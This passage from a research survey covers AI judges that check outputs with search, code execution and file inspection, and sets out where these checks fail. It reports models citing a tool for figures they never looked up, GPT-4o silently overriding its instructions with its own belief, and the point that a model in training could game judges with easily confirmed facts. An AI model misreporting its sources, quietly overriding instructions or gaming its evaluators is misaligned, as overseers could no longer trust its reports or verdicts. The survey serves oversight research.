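To discourage this, Ma and colleagues made the agent rate each set of results as helpful or not and cite the relevant passages before continuing. During training, they altered passages that the agent had rated helpful and rewarded it for becoming less confident in that rating. An agent that ignored its sources would give the same rating both times and earn nothing from this part of the reward. The test measures whether the agent responds to its evidence, but an agent can pass while relying on a source that is wrong.

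## How much do search and code tools improve a judge in direct comparisons?

TIR-Judge and Themis each combined new tools with new training, so their scores don't show how much tools alone help an ordinary judge. A direct comparison is simpler because the same model judges the same outputs with and without tools. The results range from very large gains to clear losses, and they depend heavily on how well the judge did without tools.

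Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added tools to existing judges that pick the better of two responses. Their system has three steps:

1. A model answers set questions about each response, such as whether it contains code worth running, and the answers determine which tools to use.
2. The chosen tools check each response. The fact checker splits it into single claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for it. The code tool lets a model write and run its own tests. A third tool uses the same code interpreter to check mathematics.
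3. A model reads both responses and the tools' conclusions, then picks one.

If no tool seems useful, the system returns the original judge's choice.

### Looking up facts

The factual test used 100 pairs of long answers, and researchers had inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong date, into one answer in each pair. With a simple prompt to pick the better text, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With a more detailed prompt, which asked it to write its own answer for comparison, it chose correctly 78% of the time without tools and 80% with them. The detailed prompt alone therefore improved accuracy almost as much as adding tools to the simple prompt. Non-experts were right 77% of the time, excluding pairs they called a tie.

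The two scores with tools are close because they come from almost the same system. The original judge, using either the simple or the detailed prompt, decides only the 2.2% of cases in which no tool seems useful. So the experiment compares the detailed prompt against the tools but doesn't show how well they would work together.

Search made a bigger difference in SAGE, where the judge grades one short answer at a time. Badshah and colleagues had three people grade answers using the references, then measured how well each judge agreed with the majority of those graders. The table shows Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o-mini judging its own answers.

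| What the judge could use | Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | Two-step questions (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, with the results passed straight to the judge | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search, with a summary and a check that the evidence is sufficient | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds of searching, each using what the last one found | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single round of search produced about half of the gain on the ambiguous questions and more than half on the others. A fourth round made the judge worse, because the extra sources were often redundant or irrelevant. The choice of search engine also mattered. Badshah and colleagues tried two alternatives, and with one of them the judge scored only 0.70 on the ambiguous questions after three rounds, less than it scored after one round with their usual engine.

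The 0.91 is surprisingly high. A GPT-4 judge that had the reference answers reached only 0.70 on the same task, even though the human graders had used those references too. I expect a smaller gain on other questions.

Search added little where the judge's memory was good. When judging its own TriviaQA answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference-based grader 86% of the time with or without search, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with search on two of three sets of answers. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, search raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in judging its own answers from 51% to 79%. In their later work on judges that can abstain, Badshah and colleagues found the largest gains on PopQA, where retrieval raised a small Qwen judge's accuracy from 44% to 88%.

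A judge may also receive the relevant source directly. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, giving the judge the article cut the share of correct sentences it flagged as errors from 80% to 31%, which accounted for the whole improvement. In another test, a frontier judge without the source scored 12 points lower in balanced accuracy than a mid-tier judge that had it. Judges in the second test had to decide whether a text supported a claim, which no judge can know without seeing the text, so the result probably overstates how much a source helps with questions of general knowledge.

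### Running code and checking sums

Findeis and colleagues found the largest gains on difficult programming problems. Each of 310 pairs contained a correct program from the benchmark and a faulty one written by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. They seem to have preferred the style of GPT-4's code. Tools raised accuracy from 38% to 72% for GPT-4o with the detailed prompt, and from 31% to 71% for the weaker GPT-3.5.

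Some of this gain comes from undoing a bias. GPT-4o scored 38% without tools, and random guessing would score 50%, so about 12 of the 34 points only bring it up to chance. The judge with tools was still wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs. It had to write its own tests because it didn't have the benchmark's.

On hard arithmetic, GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every version with tools. The test used 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, and the judge had to choose between the correct answer and GPT-4o's wrong one. The versions with tools were right about 56% of the time. GPT-4o had already misunderstood or miscalculated these problems, so it may have set up its checks wrongly too. Two of the answers labeled correct were actually wrong, and the versions with tools consistently rejected them, which slightly lowered their scores.

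Tools can still help with mathematics. On 483 problems from another benchmark, RewardMATH, they raised GPT-4o's score from 75.4% to 92.8% with the simple prompt and from 87.9% to 92.6% with the detailed one. Those problems were not selected for GPT-4o's failures.

On short, easy programs, GPT-4-class judges already chose correctly more than 97% of the time without tools, and adding tools lowered scores by as much as 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code introduced new errors.

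On general conversation and safety questions, where the tools were of little use, the system returned the original judge's choice 74% of the time and lost less than 2 points. Nine of the 30 mistakes the researchers read from these questions involved an unsuitable tool. For example, the system sometimes fact-checked two replies to a harmful request and chose the more accurate one instead of the refusal, which was the right choice.

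They also gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without the three-step procedure. Its results did not notably improve on any of four test sets, and with the detailed prompt it often failed to give its verdict in a usable form. Xu and colleagues' untrained judge also barely improved when it could run code. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may need less guidance.

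### Inspecting what an agent did

When an agent claims to have edited a spreadsheet, a judge with tools can open the spreadsheet and check. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 attempts at 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office documents. Both kinds of judge read a record of what the agent had done, but those with tools could also search the web or inspect a copy of the computer as the agent had left it.

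Tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so in the main comparison, Shi and colleagues' claim that their judges with tools consistently outperform the best judges without them is true of DeepSeek but not of GPT-5-mini. With a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5-mini reached 76.0, roughly tying with Gemini 3 Pro.

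F1 is a poor guide here. Based on the published error rates, a judge that accepted every attempt would average an F1 of about 67, higher than either model scored without tools. The error rates are more useful, so the table gives their averages over the seven types of task, with the balanced accuracy they imply.

| Judge | Failures accepted, without → with tools | Successes rejected, without → with tools | Balanced accuracy, without → with tools |
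|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 37% → 26% | 42% → 29% | 61% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% → 34% | 33% → 15% | 65% → 75% |

Search and code tools improved judging by 10 to 12 points, but DeepSeek improved mainly by accepting more good work. On file tasks, it accepted about half of the failed attempts with or without tools, even though the tools let it open the files.

The gains also varied a lot between tasks. Office documents make up a fifth of the attempts but provide more than three-quarters of GPT-5-mini's average gain in F1, because the average weights each type of task equally. A record of clicks may show little about how a slide turned out, which would explain why looking at the slide helps. In a smaller test of other models, tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks from 69.8 to 62.7. Running GPT-5-mini in a different agent framework lowered its score on broad web searches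 to 51.1, compared with 60.8 without tools.

Shi and colleagues also sorted the errors that judges made with tools. The table shows the approximate percentages for DeepSeek without extended reasoning.

| Type of task | Did not use a needed tool | Used the wrong tool | Misread the tool's output | Reasoned badly from correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth web research | 4 | 2 | 40 | 54 |
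| Broad web research | 12 | negligible | 57 | 31 |
| Files | 5 | 2 | 56 | 37 |
| Databases | 6 | 3 | 49 | 42 |
| Presentations | 22 | negligible | 67 | 11 |
| Text documents | negligible | negligible | 67 | 33 |
| Spreadsheets | 20 | negligible | 60 | 20 |

Each office percentage is probably based on only a few errors. But in every row, at least three-quarters of the errors happened after the judge had used a suitable tool. In SAGE, too, the most common error was bad reasoning from accurate evidence, accounting for 32 of 100 disagreements with the human graders.

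In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in the original folder. The judge compared the files and found all seven pairs. It also considered the correct reading of the instruction, but decided that the agent's reading was "defensible" and accepted the work.

In another case, the agent had to fix a neural network layer that accepted 256 inputs instead of 512. The agent changed something unrelated. The judge read the whole file and studied that change at length, but never checked the layer's size. Opening the right file didn't help because the judge didn't know what to look for.

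### Tools that only reopen the same recording

A judge with tools may still receive no new evidence. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) asked people to record themselves completing pairs of similar computer tasks. Swapping the instructions within a pair produced recordings of competent work that didn't match the request. In one, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon.

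Some judges received the whole recording at once. Others used tools to open its screenshots and action log from a disk. Neither group could inspect the finished logo or the computer itself, so both relied on the same recording. In the terms of You et al., these tools make existing material easier to inspect without adding facts.

The table shows balanced accuracy on the 528 hardest items. The last column gives the average number of images each judge opened per recording across the whole benchmark. Half of the recordings have at least 121 steps.

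| Judge | Whole recording at once (%) | With tools (%) | Images opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 80.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 | 69.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 | 70.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5 | 64.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6 | 52.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5 | 49.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 | 46.8 | 1.0 |

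A judge given the whole recording in one prompt saw every screenshot, but in less detail. To make the recording fit, the researchers shrank each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels, and for some models they also combined four screenshots into one image. A judge with tools could open the original images but saw only the ones it selected. With tools, GPT-5.5 selected images well enough to gain 12 points, while Gemma 4 31B usually opened only one image and lost 13 points.

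The number of images opened can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the most and gained almost nothing. The software that runs the judge and manages its tools also matters. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in one such program and 51.2% in another, with the same prompt and recordings.

With tools, Qwen 3.6 27B mostly became too strict. It accepted 75% of the correct recordings, down from 94% when it received everything at once, and rejected 65% of the wrong ones, up from 62%.

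How Lù and colleagues selected the hard items may exaggerate this loss. They chose items that three open models, including a larger Qwen, had often misjudged while using tools, so similar judges are probably more likely to misjudge these items with tools too. On the easier items, Qwen 3.6 27B fell only 2.4 points, from 96.0% to 93.6%, while GPT-5.5 still gained 8.2 points.

### People given passages or explanations

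Human judges can read the evidence themselves or have a model explain it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in a study of 80 people, who each checked 20 claims. The claims came from a game in which players write statements to fool others, and half were true.

People judged claims correctly 59% of the time with no help, 73% after reading ten Wikipedia passages, and 74% after reading ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true. They took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. But the two kinds of help led to very different results when ChatGPT was wrong.

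| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right (%) | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 43 |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Showing the passages beside the explanation did not clearly fix this, even though people spent time reading them. Arguments for both sides, similar to a one-round debate, made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation but also less likely to accept a right one.

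With the accuracies in the table, explanations beat passages on average only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so the two averages were nearly equal. A more accurate model would raise the average for explanations, but people would still tend to believe its mistakes. When people oversee a model that may be trying to mislead them, the last column matters more than the average.

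ChatGPT read the same passages before writing its explanations. Its own accuracy was 59.5% without the passages, about the same as that of people with no help. When it had the passages, it was more accurate than the people who read its explanations.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a newer and larger test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People checked sentences from Gemini's answers. All of them could search the web, so the study compares kinds of assistance rather than judging with and without evidence. The assistant was a model that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this work to different groups, and focused on 280 sentences about which the model was unsure.

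People were right 69.3% of the time without the assistant and 73.3% of the time when they saw its search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. No other version of the assistant significantly improved accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a short debate, made no significant difference whether the assistant was right or wrong.

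The four-point gain is fairly weak evidence on its own. The researchers tested nine versions of the assistant, and the best had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the versions worked, at least one would look this good by chance nearly one time in five. The gain is consistent, though, with Si and colleagues' finding that evidence misleads people less than a model's conclusions do.

The benefit also disappeared in a later round, after many of the participants had gained experience. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing people the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall.

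### The results side by side

The table collects the main comparisons. For people, "tools" means the passages or search results that the researchers supplied.

| Task | Judge | Measure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, in pairs | GPT-4o, simple prompt | Accuracy | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, in pairs | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | Accuracy | 78% | 80% |
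| Hard programs, in pairs | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | Accuracy | 38% | 72% |
| Easy programs, in pairs | GPT-4-class judges | Accuracy | Above 97% | Up to 9 points lower |
| Hard arithmetic, in pairs | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | Accuracy | Above 56% | About 56% |
| RewardMATH problems, in pairs | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | Accuracy | 87.9% | 92.6% |
| Short answers to ambiguous questions | GPT-4o-mini | Kappa | 0.38 | 0.91 |
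| Short answers to two-step questions | GPT-4o-mini | Kappa | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Short answers on PopQA | Qwen-8B | Accuracy | 44% | 88% |
| Agents' work | GPT-5-mini | F1 | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| Agents' work | DeepSeek-V3.2 | F1 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Recordings of computer tasks | GPT-5.5 | Balanced accuracy | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Recordings of computer tasks | Qwen 3.6 27B | Balanced accuracy | 77.6% | 70.4% |
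| Claims written to fool people | ChatGPT | Accuracy | 59.5% | 78.0% |
| Claims written to fool people | People | Accuracy | 59% | 73% |
| Sentences the model was unsure about | People who could already search | Accuracy | 69.3% | 73.3% |

Averaging these rows would be meaningless, partly because the measures have different scales. Random guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy but a kappa of zero. On the ambiguous questions, GPT-4o-mini gained 0.53 in kappa, but its accuracy on the same answers, measured against labels from a GPT-4 grader with reference answers, rose by only 13 points, from 70% to 83%.

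Some tools found facts the judge lacked, some ran programs, and those used on the recordings only let the judge re-examine material it already had. The size of each gain also depends on how researchers chose the questions. The arithmetic problems were ones GPT-4o had already failed, while judges had almost no room to improve on the easy programs. More tests on recent events would raise the average gain and more tests on easy code would lower it, even if the judges stayed the same.

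## How does checking against outside evidence go wrong?

A judge that consults outside evidence can fail in ways that a closed-book judge can't. It has to decide whether to look something up, choose what to look for, find a good source, read it correctly, and weigh it against what it already believed. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed in only about 77% of checks. Some of the best measurements of these failures come from models that answer questions instead of judging answers, but a judge has to take the same steps.

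### Deciding to look

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave models 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 required a tool, such as a share price lookup, and 250 did not. The simulated tools returned values that differed from those a model was likely to remember, so answers from memory were easy to recognize. A program and two model judges labeled each response by majority vote. The table shows six of the 19 models. The last column is a percentage of the 250 questions that needed no tool, and the others are percentages of the 750 that did.

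| Model | Used the result properly | Never called the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0 | 26.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
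| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

On the questions that required a tool, every model except Llama 3.1 8B failed most often by not calling it. The two Llama models called tools on most of the questions that didn't need one, but didn't call one on more than a fifth of the questions that did. So a judge that searches often may still not search when it needs to.

Two other models made no valid tool calls on the questions that needed them, though for one model the software that reads tool calls may have been part of the cause. Some of their answers still gave plausible figures and named a tool as the source, so someone who read only the answer would think the model had looked the figure up.

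A developer can prevent skipped lookups by making the judge search before every verdict, but the searches may not help, as Ning and colleagues' mixed results with compulsory search suggest.

### Choosing the query and finding the right page

A judge often bases its query on the answer it is checking, so a false detail in the answer can end up in the query. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots, each with its own web search, on multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. Chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions fell to between 19% and 70% when the question contained a subtle false premise. The most vulnerable one accepted the invented fact 64% of the time.

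Spotting a false premise wasn't enough to give the right answer. The chatbot that spotted the most false premises, 80%, came second in accuracy. The most accurate chatbot spotted only 59%, but made up for it by being better at finding the right story.

The chatbots made 1,497 errors in the 12,600 responses to ordinary questions. Three models sorted the errors by cause, but all three agreed on only 54.5% of them.

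| Cause of the error | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Found too little relevant material | 38.8 |
| Found a relevant source with different details | 32.7 |
| Gave an answer in an unusable format | 9.2 |
| Overrode the evidence with its own belief or reasoning | 8.2 |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 4.5 |
| Misread the right source | 3.3 |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8 |
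| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5 |

More than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot never retrieved the right page. In AJ-Bench, by contrast, most errors came after the judge had used a suitable tool, perhaps because it was often clear which file to open. The error categories don't distinguish a badly worded query from a weak search engine, since either can lead to no useful results.

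Stale pages caused few errors here because the questions stated the date and concerned events from the past day, which an old page usually wouldn't cover. They may be a bigger problem for other judges. If the question is who runs a company, a three-year-old page will have a clear answer that may no longer be true.

Reliable sources can also disagree. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who come from India. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language shipping reports gave 10% to 12%. The chatbots tended to use the English sources, and their accuracy on Hindi questions was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five languages. Suzgun and colleagues counted the BBC's figure as correct because the question came from that article, but the English figure may be accurate for a different date or a different definition of a sailor. A judge that finds only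 one figure may reject an answer that correctly reports the other.

### Many pages, one origin

Several pages that agree may all be repeating one source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of 150 matching pairs, most of the real copies were news agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner. Another 27 pairs were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

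They then tested whether judges treat copies as separate confirmations. Four judges saw 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented news outlets. The table shows what percentage of these claims each judge accepted as true. For the last column, the judge also saw a note saying that all three reports were reprints of one story.

| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports and a note |
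|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

The two smaller judges were far more likely to accept a claim after seeing it three times, even with the note that the reports had one source. Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to change because it already accepted almost any claim reported once. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance.

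Three reprints provide about as much evidence as one report, so the note should have brought Gemini 2.5 Pro back to accepting around 64% of the claims. Instead, it accepted none of them, and it also rejected true claims about invented people when the note was attached. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false.

Removing copies before the judge sees them works better than explaining to the judge that they are copies. In a simulated stream of news, showing the judge one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied false claims it accepted by 10 to 24 points. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. But matching text won't identify a common source once a journalist has rewritten the story. A second test, which compared the names, figures and quotations in two articles, identified only 11 of 63 such pairs.

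*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a stricter definition of independence. Its judge has to trace each source to an "evidence root", and two sources are independent only if they rest on separate reporting, measurements or data. This is the right test, but a judge can apply it only when it can tell from the pages where their information came from.

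Some pages are deliberately false, and planted evidence makes fact-checkers less accurate. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *GPE* (2026), replacing one of three documents with a planted one lowered one model's accuracy from 52.7% to between 39.2% and 47.5%.

### Reading the result

Most models in ToolFailBench used a tool's result once they had it. Grok 4.3 ignored the result on about 2% of the questions where it called the tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 5%, and Llama 3.1 8B on 38%. These results were short and contained the exact value needed to answer the question, so models would probably do worse with long documents.

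The typical model also ignored more results in finance (12.2%) than in cybersecurity (0.7%), by the labeling program's count, which was stricter than the majority vote. Soni suggests that models may have plausible share prices and company values in memory that compete with the tool's. A model that answers with the old price may have overlooked the new one or rejected it as wrong, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between these cases.

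### When the source contradicts the judge's memory

*Judging Against the Reference* tests what a judge does with evidence it doesn't believe. The procedure is:

1. Take a question and its reference answer. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference is Shere Khan.
2. Replace the reference with a wrong answer that the judge doesn't believe. A random swap uses the answer to another question, in this case "Bing Russell". A plausible swap uses a more believable answer written by GPT-5.
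3. Write one sentence that agrees with the original reference and another that agrees with the replacement.
4. Ask the judge to grade both sentences against each reference.

The instructions define a correct answer as one that matches the reference, so the judge should accept "Bing Russell" when that is the reference. The researchers tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. The table shows the judges' accuracy with the original reference and with the replacement on the science questions, where most judges did worst.

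| Judge | Random swap (%) | Plausible swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7 → 35.1 | 84.7 → 69.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% on this test, and one that ignored the reference and graded perfectly from memory would score zero. GPT-4o came close to rejecting everything after a random swap. It accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the replacement and rejected 86% of those that matched the original. Qwen2.5 72B relied more on memory, accepting 77% of the original answers even though the reference contradicted them.

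The paper concludes that every judge is substantially vulnerable, but GPT-5 never lost more than three points on any set of questions. Larger models in the same family were sometimes worse, so size doesn't explain the difference. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help, though not reliably. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 98.3% to 58.3% on the science questions.

Several results suggest that the judge's memory causes the problem. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could follow the procedure when they agreed with the reference. Replacing the reference with a famous person's name lowered accuracy more than replacing it with an obscure person's name. The drop was smallest for facts that change quickly, about which a judge probably has weaker beliefs.

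Prompting didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o, the only judge the researchers tried it on. After a random swap on the science questions, its accuracy dropped by 48.7 points with the standard prompt. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, although the same prompt helped with plausible swaps.

The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o overrode the reference with its own knowledge. In the Mowgli example, it reasoned that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should fail for repeating the error.

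### When distrust is reasonable

GPT-4o broke its instructions in the Mowgli example, but it was right about the book. Krumdick and colleagues found that reference answers contain mistakes, and a judge that accepts every reference will pass those mistakes on.

Whether a judge should trust its memory over a source depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose its memory is right on 95% of questions of some type, a source is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the memory is right about two times in three. If the source is instead right 99% of the time, it is right in about five out of six disagreements. So a judge can sensibly doubt a random website that contradicts basic chemistry, but it should usually believe an official record of something that happened after its training ended.

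When a judge grades an answer against a reference, a single verdict can't show both whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference is right. A judge that thinks the reference is wrong can still grade by it and report the problem separately, so that a person can correct the reference. If the judge instead silently grades by its own belief, nobody knows that the two conflicted.

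A judge can also trust a source too much when it supports an answer the judge already leaned toward. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer that was already plausible to them. Experiments that replace a tool's result with an arbitrary value can miss this problem because they test how judges handle implausible evidence. A common misconception that appears both on a web page and in the judge's memory may be harder to catch.

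### Judging work that already cites its evidence

Research agents write long reports with citations, and a judge has to decide whether the cited sources support the claims. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) introduces REFLECT, a benchmark that tests whether judges notice when the sources don't. The researchers took records and reports from research agents and had a model add one fault to each, such as a citation to a source that doesn't support the claim. Two people checked every change. The judge scored the original and the altered version separately, and it succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

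The best judge for each kind of work detected 45.7% of the faults in reasoning, 54.5% of those in tool use and 47.5% of those in final reports. A tie counts as a failure, so these figures aren't comparable to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A judge that gave every version the same score would get 0%, and some small judges came close to that.

The table divides the faults in tool use into three kinds and shows the percentage each judge detected.

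| Judge | Wrong choice of tool (11 pairs) | Bad search terms or irrelevant results (67 pairs) | Claims the sources don't support (54 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.6 | 59.7 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9 | 55.2 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.8 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.4 | 28.4 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5 | 28.4 | 22.2 |

Most of these judges were worse at spotting unsupported claims than wrong tool choices, though GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern. The first column has only 11 pairs, so the exact percentages mean little. The difference is still plausible, because a judge can spot a wrong tool just by comparing the request with the tool's name, whereas checking a claim requires finding the right passage and comparing it closely with the claim.

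Judges did much better when they looked at one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's detection of reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. However, the researchers had picked out the step that contained the fault. In practice, a judge would have to check every step, and these results don't show how many sound steps it would mark down.

### True evidence for a false conclusion

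A judge can read an accurate source correctly and still miss that it doesn't answer the question. Suzgun and colleagues describe chatbots that gave the correct figure for a country's crude oil imports when the question asked about all its imports. A judge that searched for the figure would find a page confirming it, and might accept the answer unless it noticed that the figure covered only oil.

Errors are harder to catch when they lie in the inference from one claim to another. Suppose a report says that a town hired 50 police officers in 2023, that burglaries fell by 10% the next year, and that the new officers therefore reduced burglary. If burglaries fell by 12% in neighboring towns that hired no new officers, the conclusion is probably wrong. A fact-checker that splits the report into separate claims can confirm the first two in official records and still miss this error. To catch it,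 the judge has to think to check the neighboring towns, which the report never mentions.

Claims with several parts cause a similar difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly labeled 73.8% of 355 individual parts of claims but only 52.7% of 638 whole claims. The parts came from only some of the claims, so the comparison is rough. The labels also included grades such as "mostly true" and "half true", so the judge had to decide how much each part mattered, which it could not look up in any source.

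Confirming a true but irrelevant fact can do harm, as it did to the smaller judge in the experiment with fictional continents. A debater or a model in training could exploit this by filling an answer with facts that are easy to confirm.

### Which failures leave a trace

A closed-book judge's log contains only the question, the answer and the judge's explanation, which may sound just as convincing when the judge is wrong. An open-world check also records the judge's searches and their results. The table shows how much that record would help an overseer, with the two main closed-book failures at the end for comparison.

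| Failure | What an overseer could see in the log | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge never searched | No tool call before the verdict | Compulsory search |
| The query repeated a false detail | The query, though not that the detail is false | Queries based on the question alone, unless the question is wrong too |
| The search missed the right page | Irrelevant or outdated results | A better search engine, or access to more sources |
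| Several pages copied one source | Matching text, unless someone rewrote it | Showing the judge one copy |
| The judge misread or overrode the source | A verdict that conflicts with the source | A stronger judge, or a second source |
| The evidence didn't answer the question | Nothing unusual | A judge that notices what is missing |
| Closed-book: the judge's memory was wrong | Nothing unusual | A lookup |
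| Closed-book: the judge shared the author's mistake | Nothing unusual | A lookup, if the sources don't share the mistake |

A simple program can find every verdict that the judge gave without searching. Cases where the judge ignored search results are harder to detect automatically, because the judge may have used the right value but worded it differently. In ToolFailBench, the two model judges together overruled the program's label in 8.4% of cases. When a verdict conflicts with a source, the log shows the conflict but not whether the verdict or the source is right.

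Better tools help most with missing pages and simple copies. They help much less when the evidence doesn't answer the question, because the judge has to notice that something is missing before it can search for it. They can't help when every available source repeats a mistake the judge already believes. The log will then show a relevant query, several pages that agree and a verdict that follows from them, much as it would if the answer were right.

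## When is a lookup, a test run or a formal proof worth its cost?

Outside evidence is worth consulting when it prevents more loss than it costs to obtain. Let q be the chance that the judge's closed-book verdict is wrong, r the chance that its verdict is still wrong after the check, L the cost of a wrong verdict and c the cost of the check. The check pays when

(q − r) × L > c.

The table applies this rule to two invented cases. In both, a wrong verdict costs $2 and a check costs one cent.

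| Illustrative case | Wrong without the check | Wrong with the check | Expected saving per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a judge is unsure of a birth date and looks it up | 40% | 5% | 0.35 × $2 = $0.70 |
| B: a judge that is good at reading short programs relies on an unreliable testing tool | 5% | 8% | −0.03 × $2 = −$0.06 |

In case A, the lookup saves 70 times what it costs, and it would still be worth its cost if a wrong verdict cost only three cents. In case B, the tool would do harm even if it were free. A similar effect may explain why tools made judges less accurate on easy programs.

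Case B assumes that the judge always adopts the tool's result. If the tool's errors are independent of the judge's, the two will disagree on about 12% of programs, and the judge could send those to a person. When they agree, both are wrong only about 0.5% of the time. So a tool that is less accurate than the judge can still be useful for flagging programs that need human review.

The rule also gives every mistake the same cost. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty, accepting a faulty one costs $100, and rejecting a good one costs $1. Without the tool, the judge accepts four faulty programs and rejects one good one, which costs $401. With the tool, it accepts one faulty program and rejects seven good ones, which costs $107. The judge makes eight mistakes instead of five, as in case B, but the tool now saves $294, many times its own cost.

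### Searching only when the judge is unsure

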